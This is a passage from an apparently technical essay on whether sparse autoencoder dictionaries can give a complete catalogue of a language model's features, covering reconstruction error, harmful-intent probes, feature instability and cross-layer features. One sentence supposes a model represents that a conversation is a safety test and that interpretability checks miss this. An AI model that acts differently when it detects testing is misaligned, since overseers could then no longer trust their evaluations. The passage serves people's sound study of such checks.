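Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows the real α or β. To estimate α, they looked at Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. When they ranked the latents by how often each is active, the frequencies fell with a slope between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their definition, however, the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless regime. They also warn that tiling would distort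 the slope, so the slope is weak evidence either way.

The evidence on β is more reassuring. When the points on artificial spheres varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be more or less strongly active, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. On hollow spheres, where the distance was fixed, β was about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions, and high-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. Michaud and colleagues consider the first case more realistic and probably the strongest argument against the worry.

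Heavy tiling should also be visible in a dictionary, because latents packed along one curve point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they checked. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents nearly parallel to another latent, but in the dictionary they examined more closely, the other latent was always dead. They found a larger share of near-parallel latents for Inception-v1, an image model, though these could be duplicates.

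In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can capture a manifold. A small group of latents can serve as coordinates for the whole shape, or many latents can each cover one region. In practice they found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* illustrates dilution with a manifold for temperature. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but a person checking the catalogue one entry at a time could approve every fragment of the manifold without learning that the model represents temperature as a continuous quantity. To address this, Goodfire groups latents by the statistical dependence between their activations, then examines the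 shape that each group spans. The method recovered several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, but it can rebuild a manifold only from latents already in the dictionary.

### What remains in the reconstruction error

Much of what a dictionary misses ends up in the reconstruction error. (Not all of it does, because other latents can sometimes add up to the right activation, as money and law did for tax fraud.) If the error fell to zero as dictionaries grew, researchers could at least say that the dictionary accounted for the whole activation. Gao and colleagues found that their data fitted much better with a formula in which it never does:

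error = (a term that shrinks as the dictionary grows) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 · ln k).

Here k is the number of latents allowed to be active on each token, and an error of 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. When k is 32, the constant is about 0.20, so according to the formula, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Raising k to 128 lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

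The exact figure is uncertain. In the conference version, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also fit the error against training compute, with a constant of 0.09. Both values are extrapolations far beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained.

Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain "other kinds of structures" or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Pure noise contains no features, so a catalogue could be complete without accounting for it. But if the constant in the error curve comes from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, the curve would level off with that structure still missing, however large the dictionary.

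Engels and colleagues took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and, for each dictionary, fitted a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the original activation. On activations not used in the fitting, the formula explained about half of the error vector's variance, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. A similar formula for the size of the error explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in many cases.

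If the dictionary has no latent for some feature, the error on each token contains that feature's direction in proportion to the feature's strength. A linear formula can recover this part of the error from the activation, so missing features would make the error more predictable than random noise would. Engels and colleagues concluded that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large groups of directions.

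In the middle layers of the Gemma models, at a fixed number of active latents, the linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, but the part that the linear formula can't predict stayed roughly constant. In other layers, that part declined somewhat. If larger dictionaries contain more features and only the linear part shrinks, the features still to be learned are presumably in the linear part.

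To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features than the linear part, rather than none.

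However, the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Some of the nonlinear error may come from the autoencoder itself, since a linear formula could predict half of that error's variance from the autoencoder's output. Whatever its origin, the nonlinear error contains something that a list of latents leaves out.

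Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. The average error could therefore be low even if no dictionary in the series handles a particular kind of text well.

### What a probe or a second dictionary can find

Researchers can test a dictionary for a specific concept by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations for labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful intent in users' requests, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The test set included kinds of request absent from the training data, new jailbreaks (wording that bypasses a model's safeguards), and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

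On unfamiliar requests, a probe on the full activations scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. The best single latent did much worse and failed to separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training examples. Probes that combined around 20 latents could fit the training examples but did less well on unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the full probe.

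The team also trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, with all the latents available. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the dictionary further trained on chat. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error, and a test on familiar requests alone would have made the loss look negligible.

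Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for this result, and not all of them imply that the model has a harmful-intent feature that the dictionary missed. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or not at all. Or it may represent misleading patterns in the training examples just as well as the real signal. They guessed that the cause was a mix of these. In every case, the lack of a catalogue entry for harmful intent would not show that the model's activations lack the information.

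The result was one reason the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. A conference paper from the same year, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes on latents occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results. The paper did not rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders.

A second dictionary can also contain latents that the first one lacks. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained dictionaries on the small language model Pythia-70M, allowing each latent's direction to use only a few of the layer's 512 numbers, chosen at random before training. With seven numbers per latent, between 81 and 85 per cent of the latents, depending on the calculation, had no counterpart in ordinary dictionaries. Mendoza-Smith counted two latents as counterparts if both were active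 on at least a tenth of the tokens on which either was active.

Two controls weaken the evidence that ordinary dictionaries miss a large number of features. By the same measure, two ordinary dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point did not match on 68 per cent of their latents. And when Mendoza-Smith replaced each latent's activity with a random set of tokens of the same size, 97 per cent counted as new, so rarity alone makes a latent look new. Two language models also rated the restricted dictionary's latents as less coherent than ordinary ones, at 2.8 against 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the new latents may well be features that ordinary dictionaries miss, but the experiment can't separate these from artefacts of the restriction.

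### Whether better autoencoders reduce the misses

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply, with some evidence, that these are faults of particular designs. Gao and colleagues changed the starting values and added a training term that uses dead latents to model the reconstruction error. Only 7 per cent of the latents in their 16-million dictionary were dead, against 65 per cent in the largest Sonnet dictionary, although the models and sizes differ. They also assembled 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, and found the single latent that best matched each one. The matches generally improved as dictionaries grew.

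Some of the reconstruction error comes from choosing the wrong latents for a token, and researchers can reduce this part without learning a new dictionary. Mendoza-Smith replaced the usual one-step calculation with a slower method that picks latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths after each pick, which cut the error by 15 to 25 per cent. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic, but they found Matryoshka autoencoders encouraging because a fairly small change to the training objective made substantial progress on the problem of latents that absorb or merge other features.

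Goodfire adds that the published comparisons may underestimate what dictionaries offer in messier practical settings, because they mostly use clean, well-labelled data. The company has an interest in the method, but the point is reasonable, since much real data is poorly labelled.

These replies show that the misses can shrink, but it is less clear that they shrink in the ways that matter. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that newer designs reconstruct activations better, but that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Engels and colleagues also tried a better way of choosing latents on the Gemma dictionaries, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

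When a new dictionary learning design finds features that an older one could not, it weakens the earlier estimates of the feature total, because the old discovery curve was levelling off at the limit of the method rather than at the network's feature total. Nobody can tell from the new curve alone whether it is also levelling off at the limit of its method.

### Checks to ask for

A judge who hears that a catalogue is complete should ask for evidence that the curve for latents cannot supply:

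- **The error at several dictionary sizes, with the number of active latents held fixed.** The researchers should report the constant that the error approaches, how much of the error a linear formula can predict, and which kinds of text have the largest errors. A tiny error is not sufficient either. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reproduce every activation perfectly and reveal no structure at all.
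- **The cost of replacing the activations with the reconstruction.** The choice of yardstick matters here. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance, measured against the very poor performance that results from setting the activations to zero. Measured differently, the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.
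- **A search for manifolds.** The researchers should look for living latents that point in nearly the same direction, group latents whose activity is statistically related, and report how the count changes when each group counts as one feature.
- **A second search of what the first one left over.** This could be a new autoencoder trained on the reconstruction error, or a dictionary of a different design. New latents should count as missed features only if they pass controls for rarity and for random starting points.
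- **Probes for the dangerous concepts named in the safety claim.** The researchers should train one probe on the original activations and one on the reconstruction, then compare them on unfamiliar examples. If the first does better, the dictionary has lost relevant information. If they do equally well, that is reassuring only about the concepts for which someone thought to collect examples.

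## Different dictionaries, different counts

If researchers change a dictionary's size, the number of latents active at once, or just the random seed used in training, they get a different list of features, and any total they infer from the list changes too. They therefore can't assume they are counting a fixed set, as a naturalist can when estimating how many butterfly species live in a valley.

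Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. An atomic unit does not break down into smaller ones. A feature total needs something like a canonical set, because otherwise the number of features in a model depends on how researchers choose to divide up its activations.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

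Splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. The count went up by two, although both dictionaries picked out the same kind of text.

Absorption can change what an entry covers without changing the count. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions at right angles, and the word "lion" activates each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would need a total strength of 2. If the "lion" latent tilts halfway towards the other direction, it can reproduce the whole activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the tilt, and the "starts with L" latent does not activate on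 "lion". A latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps wherever a more specific latent takes over, and a checker who relied on the label would not know about them.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports both splitting and absorption in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. To detect splitting, the researchers trained probes to recognise words beginning with a given letter from only a few latents. They treated a sharp improvement from one extra latent as a sign of a split. A second latent helped considerably for L but made little difference for N. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary to find more features may also create more gaps in the general ones.

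In composition, a latent stands for a combination of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small dictionary can have one latent for each of these six features, so a blue square activates two latents. If a larger dictionary has a latent for each of the nine combinations, the same square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, which pushes the larger dictionary towards the nine combinations.

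Confusing the two ways of counting can make an incomplete catalogue look complete. Suppose someone correctly estimates that the network has six features, three shapes and three colours, and the catalogue has six entries, one for each shape in red and one for each shape in green. The catalogue matches the estimate even though it has no entries for blue shapes.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested sparse autoencoders on a tiny network whose true features they knew. There were two sets of two features, and each input combined one feature from each set. The autoencoders mostly learned the four possible pairs instead of the four features, and adjusting the usual training settings did not reliably help. Some autoencoders still learned pairs when three-quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, so constant pairing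 in the data does not fully explain the result. Because there were as many pairs as features, counting the latents would have given the right total even though the latents represented the wrong things. Anders and colleagues expected the problem to fade with larger sets of features, where any particular pair becomes rare.

If a dictionary's width is unlimited, its number of latents need not be related to the number of features. The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe could have a separate latent for every data point, so the number of latents would depend on how much text the researchers had collected.

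### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one's reconstruction, the latent carries information the smaller one lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice.

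Trying every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by that rule, and the other 879 each resembled at least one of the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text where that latent was active. For Gemma, they set the threshold at 0.4 after exploring the data.

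They also tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

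The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the shorter list of 2,304 leaves out much of what distinguishes the 49,152 latents and is not a reliable count of the layer's features. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since no single size works for every purpose.

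### The same data with a different random start

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. For two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

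The share of latents with no counterpart in any other dictionary fell only slowly as researchers trained more dictionaries. With nine dictionaries, it still averaged about 35 per cent, and the trend suggested that it would level off above zero. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. A researcher who had trained only one of the other dictionaries could have missed it.

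In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about three-quarters did. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

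The proportions depended on how the autoencoder kept its descriptions sparse. The ReLU autoencoders in the table penalise the total strength of the latents, the TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, and the JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, below which it stays inactive.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
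|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable but explains the least variance. Longer training doesn't remove the instability. In the TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents, the unstable share levelled off near 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

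Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much larger effect of sparsity. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, and called a latent stable if both other dictionaries contained a match. The share of stable latents was 64.2 per cent with 64 latents active per token, 55.7 per cent with 128, and 3.4 per cent with 256.

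Inactive latents explain only part of the collapse. With 256 latents active at a time, 21.4 per cent of latents were active often enough to analyse, and even among those, only about 16 per cent were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an autoencoder with that many active latents may reconstruct it well without finding concise descriptions. I don't expect every dictionary to do this badly, but a total based on that setting would be close to meaningless.

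Lim and colleagues also looked for signs of stability that can be measured in a single dictionary. The best was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because there would be more ways to arrange them. Crowding separated stable from unstable latents with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent is active. Researchers could use low crowding to flag latents that another training run would probably not reproduce.

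Unstable latents may not matter much for ordinary text. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did far less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tor". This is less reassuring for a safety check, because a feature with little average effect can still matter in a rare case.

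The unstable latents in different dictionaries also occupied much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each dictionary had found roughly the same plane and divided it up differently, so the number of latents in the plane was not a reliable measure of the number of features there.

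### Estimating a total from two dictionaries

Two overlapping dictionaries seem to offer a way to estimate the total. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose dictionary A has 600,000 features, dictionary B has 500,000, and 400,000 appear in both. A has then found 80 per cent of B's features. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 600,000 features are 80 per cent of the total:

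total ≈ (600,000 × 500,000) / 400,000 = 750,000.

The combined list contains 600,000 + 500,000 − 400,000 = 700,000 features, so it looks 93 per cent complete.

Now suppose the model has another 250,000 features that neither dictionary can find because both use the same method. The true total is 1 million, and the combined list is 70 per cent complete. A still has 600,000 features, B has 500,000 and they share 400,000, so the estimate remains 750,000.

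Even without invisible features, the estimate is too low if some features are easier for both dictionaries to find. Suppose 300,000 features are common enough that both dictionaries include them. Among the rarer features, A has 300,000, B has 200,000 and they share 100,000, which implies 600,000 rarer features and 900,000 in all. The combined list is then only 78 per cent complete. Real dictionaries show some of this bias. In the experiment with 96 dictionaries, stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent.

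A stricter matching rule can instead raise the estimate, because fewer of the 400,000 pairs would count as the same feature. If 250,000 pairs remained, the estimated total would rise to 1.2 million. The combined list would grow to 850,000 features but appear only 71 per cent complete. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised their similarity threshold, the stable share fell for every design they compared.

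The published overlaps suggest that recapture is a poor fit for dictionaries. If two dictionaries of equal size share a given fraction of their latents, the estimate is the size divided by that fraction, which gives about 78,000 features for the Pythia pair and 437,000 for the Llama pair. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as dictionaries grew, so doubling their size would more than double the estimated total. Larger random samples from a fixed population should overlap more, because each contains a greater share of it. Larger dictionaries may reach rarer features that training finds less consistently, or they may divide the same activations more arbitrarily, and in both cases the formula gives the wrong answer.

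### When only one dictionary fits

A fixed set of features could still exist even if training fails to find it. Those features can be recovered from the data only if the dictionary that lists them is identifiable, meaning that the data rule out every alternative except the same entries in a different order.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) sets out a classic condition for a simpler problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the description of each activation is unknown. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions that each use m or fewer latents. If an activation had two such descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which contradicts the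 spark being greater than 2m.

The dictionary of money, law and tax fraud fails this test for descriptions that use two latents. Its tax fraud direction equals 0.6 times money plus 0.8 times law, so the three directions can cancel out and the spark is 3. This is why the same activation had two exact descriptions.

Researchers need stronger conditions when they must also learn the directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of M atomic features, and that small sets of their directions never come close to cancelling out. The inputs must also cover every combination of K features, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary uses fewer active latents, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many.

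The colours and shapes example doesn't meet the condition on inputs, because no shape is both red and blue. The inputs therefore don't cover every combination of two features, and the nine-entry dictionary can use fewer active latents than the six-entry one. Checking the condition directly would be infeasible for a real model, since 1,000 features have more than 10²³ combinations of ten.

The theory predicts that, if the sparsity is well chosen, larger dictionaries will keep the most common features and add rarer ones. Researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. Some broad features became harder to find as dictionaries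 grew, then returned at still larger sizes. This is hard to explain if larger dictionaries only divide features more finely.

I think this is the best evidence here that dictionaries recover something fixed, at least among common features. But it comes from embedding models and does not give the total number of features. According to the paper, the true number of atoms is unknown and probably very large.

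Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result about when the activations of a network that learns to classify inputs reveal the hidden variables those inputs depend on. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels require, the best possible network represents the relevant information linearly. Dictionary learning can then recover the individual variables if few are active at once and a spark condition holds. With too few dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear and the guarantee fails. In an experiment where the labels required eight dimensions, a nonlinear network outperformed a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, while both were almost perfect at eight and ten. To apply the guarantee to a language model, researchers would have to show that it has enough dimensions for everything its predictions depend on.

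Even if a model meets such conditions, an autoencoder may not find the right dictionary. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn allow unique descriptions. The paper also suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to reach the solutions for which practical guarantees exist. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) avoids assumptions about how the data arose, but it relies on conditions for a local optimum, which a different dictionary could also meet.

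### What to fix before quoting a total

A total is well defined only once researchers have fixed the method, the number of active latents, the width of the dictionary and the rule for matching latents. On GPT-2, switching from ReLU to TopK at almost the same sparsity raised the unstable share from 0.3 to 9.8 per cent. The matching rule has to cover splits and combinations as well as near-duplicates. If one dictionary has a single latent for base64 and another has three, the rule has to determine whether the combined list contains one feature, three or four. The catalogue and the total must also follow the same rule. Otherwise, any agreement between them could be like that in the example of the six red and green shapes.

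Researchers should then change these choices one at a time and report how much the total changes. If it barely changes, that is some evidence of a fixed set of features. If it keeps rising as the dictionary gets wider, they have no grounds for treating any one total as the number of features in a complete list.

Researchers can make a list of features more reproducible without determining how long it should be. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. It had 16,384 entries because they had chosen that number in advance.

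## Features spread across layers

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, like most published ones, cover only one place in the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers traced how Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and found latents for intermediate steps such as California and the Los Angeles Lakers. For some other prompts, they mainly found latents for words in the prompt or the upcoming output. They suspected that in those cases most of the relevant computation happened before or after the layer they studied.

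A claim about the whole model has to combine estimates from its layers, but adding up the layer totals leads to two errors. A feature that persists through several layers is counted once in each, and a feature spread thinly over several layers may not be counted at all.

### Adding up three layers

Suppose three layers hold 1,000,000 features each. All three share 700,000 of these, and the other 300,000 in each layer are unique to it. The layers' totals add up to 3,000,000, but the number of distinct features is

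700,000 + 3 × 300,000 = 1,600,000.

If three layers each have 1,000,000 features, we can infer from these totals alone only that the number of distinct features is between 1,000,000 (if the layers hold identical features) and 3,000,000 (if they share none).

Double counting in the total makes a catalogue look less complete than it is. A complete list of 1,600,000 features would appear 53 per cent complete if the total counted them as 3,000,000. Double counting in the catalogue is more dangerous because it can hide missing features. If the whole model has 2,000,000 distinct features, a catalogue of 3,000,000 entries from these three layers looks more than complete, although it is missing 400,000 features.

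Even a sum that counts some features three times may not be a valid upper limit, because it can leave out features that are spread across layers. Suppose three layers each write a third of the same feature to the residual stream, in the same direction. If the whole feature has size 1, its size in each layer's output is 1/3 and its squared size is 1/9. Autoencoders are trained on squared error, so a latent for this feature removes at most a ninth of the error it would remove if a single layer wrote the whole feature. Even without a sparsity penalty, the feature would have to occur nine times as often for its latent to reduce the training loss by the same amount.

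The sparsity penalty can exclude it altogether. Let s be the size of the feature in one layer's output, f the strength of a latent that represents it, and λ the penalty per unit of strength. Each time the feature occurs, it adds

(s − f)² + λ·f

to the loss. Raising f above zero lowers this only if s is greater than λ/2. With λ at 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. A feature of size 1 is worth representing, but a third of it is not, and a larger dictionary doesn't change that. All three dictionaries leave the feature out, and all three discovery curves can level off without it.

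The two errors can cancel. If the model has 1,400,000 of these spread features and 1,600,000 others, the true total is 3,000,000. The sum of the three layers' totals then equals the true total, but the catalogue is missing 47 per cent of the features.

### Why features spread

Cross-layer superposition occurs when one feature is spread over several layers. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3 Sonnet believed that many features in large models are spread this way, because training often doesn't favor putting a feature in one layer over another. Later layers read the residual stream, which is a sum, so they receive the same vector whether one layer wrote the whole feature or three layers wrote a third each. The researchers suspected that cross-layer superposition starts in fairly small models and gets worse with scale.

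*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes neighbouring layers as "almost parallel branches". Two successive layers read the same residual stream, except that the later one also receives what the earlier one added. If the model has more layers than it needs, each layer can do part of a one-step computation.

Training a dictionary on the residual stream recovers some of these features. In the invented example, the three thirds add up to a feature of size 1 after the last of the three layers, well above the threshold of 0.4. The researchers chose the residual stream for Sonnet partly for this reason, but a dictionary trained there captures only what earlier layers have written. If layers 10, 20 and 30 write the thirds, a dictionary trained after layer 15 receives only a third of the feature. The researchers wrote that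 features partly represented by later layers would still be impossible to interpret properly, and called the problem very fundamental.

Reading activations near the end of the model would include every layer's contribution, but only the part that remains by then. Layer 5 might write a feature, layer 8 might use it, and layer 12 might cancel it by writing the opposite vector. A dictionary trained on activations after layer 12 then couldn't learn the feature. For example, a representation that the current conversation is a safety test could influence the reply and be gone before the layer that researchers read.

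### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced it in a note they described as preliminary, train it as follows:

1. The crosscoder multiplies each layer's activations by a table of weights for that layer and adds up the results over all layers. The rest of the calculation is the same as in an ordinary autoencoder, but each latent gets a single strength for the whole model.
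2. Each latent also has a separate direction in every layer. To reconstruct a layer, the crosscoder adds up the directions for that layer, each multiplied by the latent's shared strength.
3. Training keeps down the reconstruction errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. For each latent, the penalty is its strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its directions.

Under this design, representations in two layers count as one feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted one dictionary to all layers, which treats a feature as the same across layers only if its direction does not change. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but drifted substantially even where the latent remained strong. Matching features across separate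 dictionaries by direction would therefore count many persistent features more than once and inflate the total.

In a hypothetical model, features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them to form feature 3, which is present in the last three. A separate dictionary for each layer would give 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these features, whereas an ideal crosscoder would have three.

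To measure the effect, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss. This indicates that many latents in the separate autoencoders represent the same structure, but it doesn't show how many are duplicates. The crosscoder was less efficient to train, by a factor of about two at large compute budgets, because every latent connects to every layer.

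The number of latents required also depends on the design of the crosscoder. In one variant, each latent reads a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This variant needed a dictionary three to four times larger to perform as well as the unrestricted crosscoder. Someone who treated dictionary size as a feature count would therefore get a higher total from this variant for the same model.

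Crosscoders are less certain to recover thinly spread features because of their penalty. Lindsey and colleagues add up the lengths of a latent's directions across layers, so each layer's share of the loss has the same form as in a separate autoencoder. If a crosscoder were trained on the three layer outputs in the invented example, each third of the feature would still fall below the threshold of 0.4, and leaving the feature out would give the lowest loss.

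Lindsey and colleagues also describe a penalty on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's directions. The three directions of length 1/3 then have a joint length of √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58, which is above the threshold, so the crosscoder would represent the feature. They wrote that this version better describes all the layers together with few active latents. They used the other penalty in all their experiments, partly because it allows a fair comparison with separate autoencoders.

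The experiments do not show how common cross-layer superposition is. Most latents were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it, often changing gradually, and many were present in most or all layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce a gradual build-up, but one layer could also create a feature and the next amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues thought that distinguishing these two explanations would require further research, ideally on the circuits involved.

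Standard crosscoders may not combine evidence from many layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that a latent's directions have similar lengths across layers, but that its activation effectively depends on only one or two layers on average. Such a latent can still reduce double counting, since it reconstructs a persistent feature in many layers, but it is weak evidence that the crosscoder has found features that no single layer holds clearly. The paper proposes a modified design to address this.

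### Cross-layer transcoders

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP that imitates the original but has only a few neurons active at once, where the original has many.

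*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to several layers. Each latent in its cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer 3 is therefore a sum of contributions from latents that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. If three MLPs each write a third of a feature, one latent at the first of those layers can account for all three parts, provided the information needed to compute the feature is already available there. The sparsity penalty uses the joint length of a latent's directions, so it penalises thinly spread features less than the penalty in the crosscoder experiments does.

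Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50 per cent of cases. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easier tokens. The reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they trained 30 million latents.

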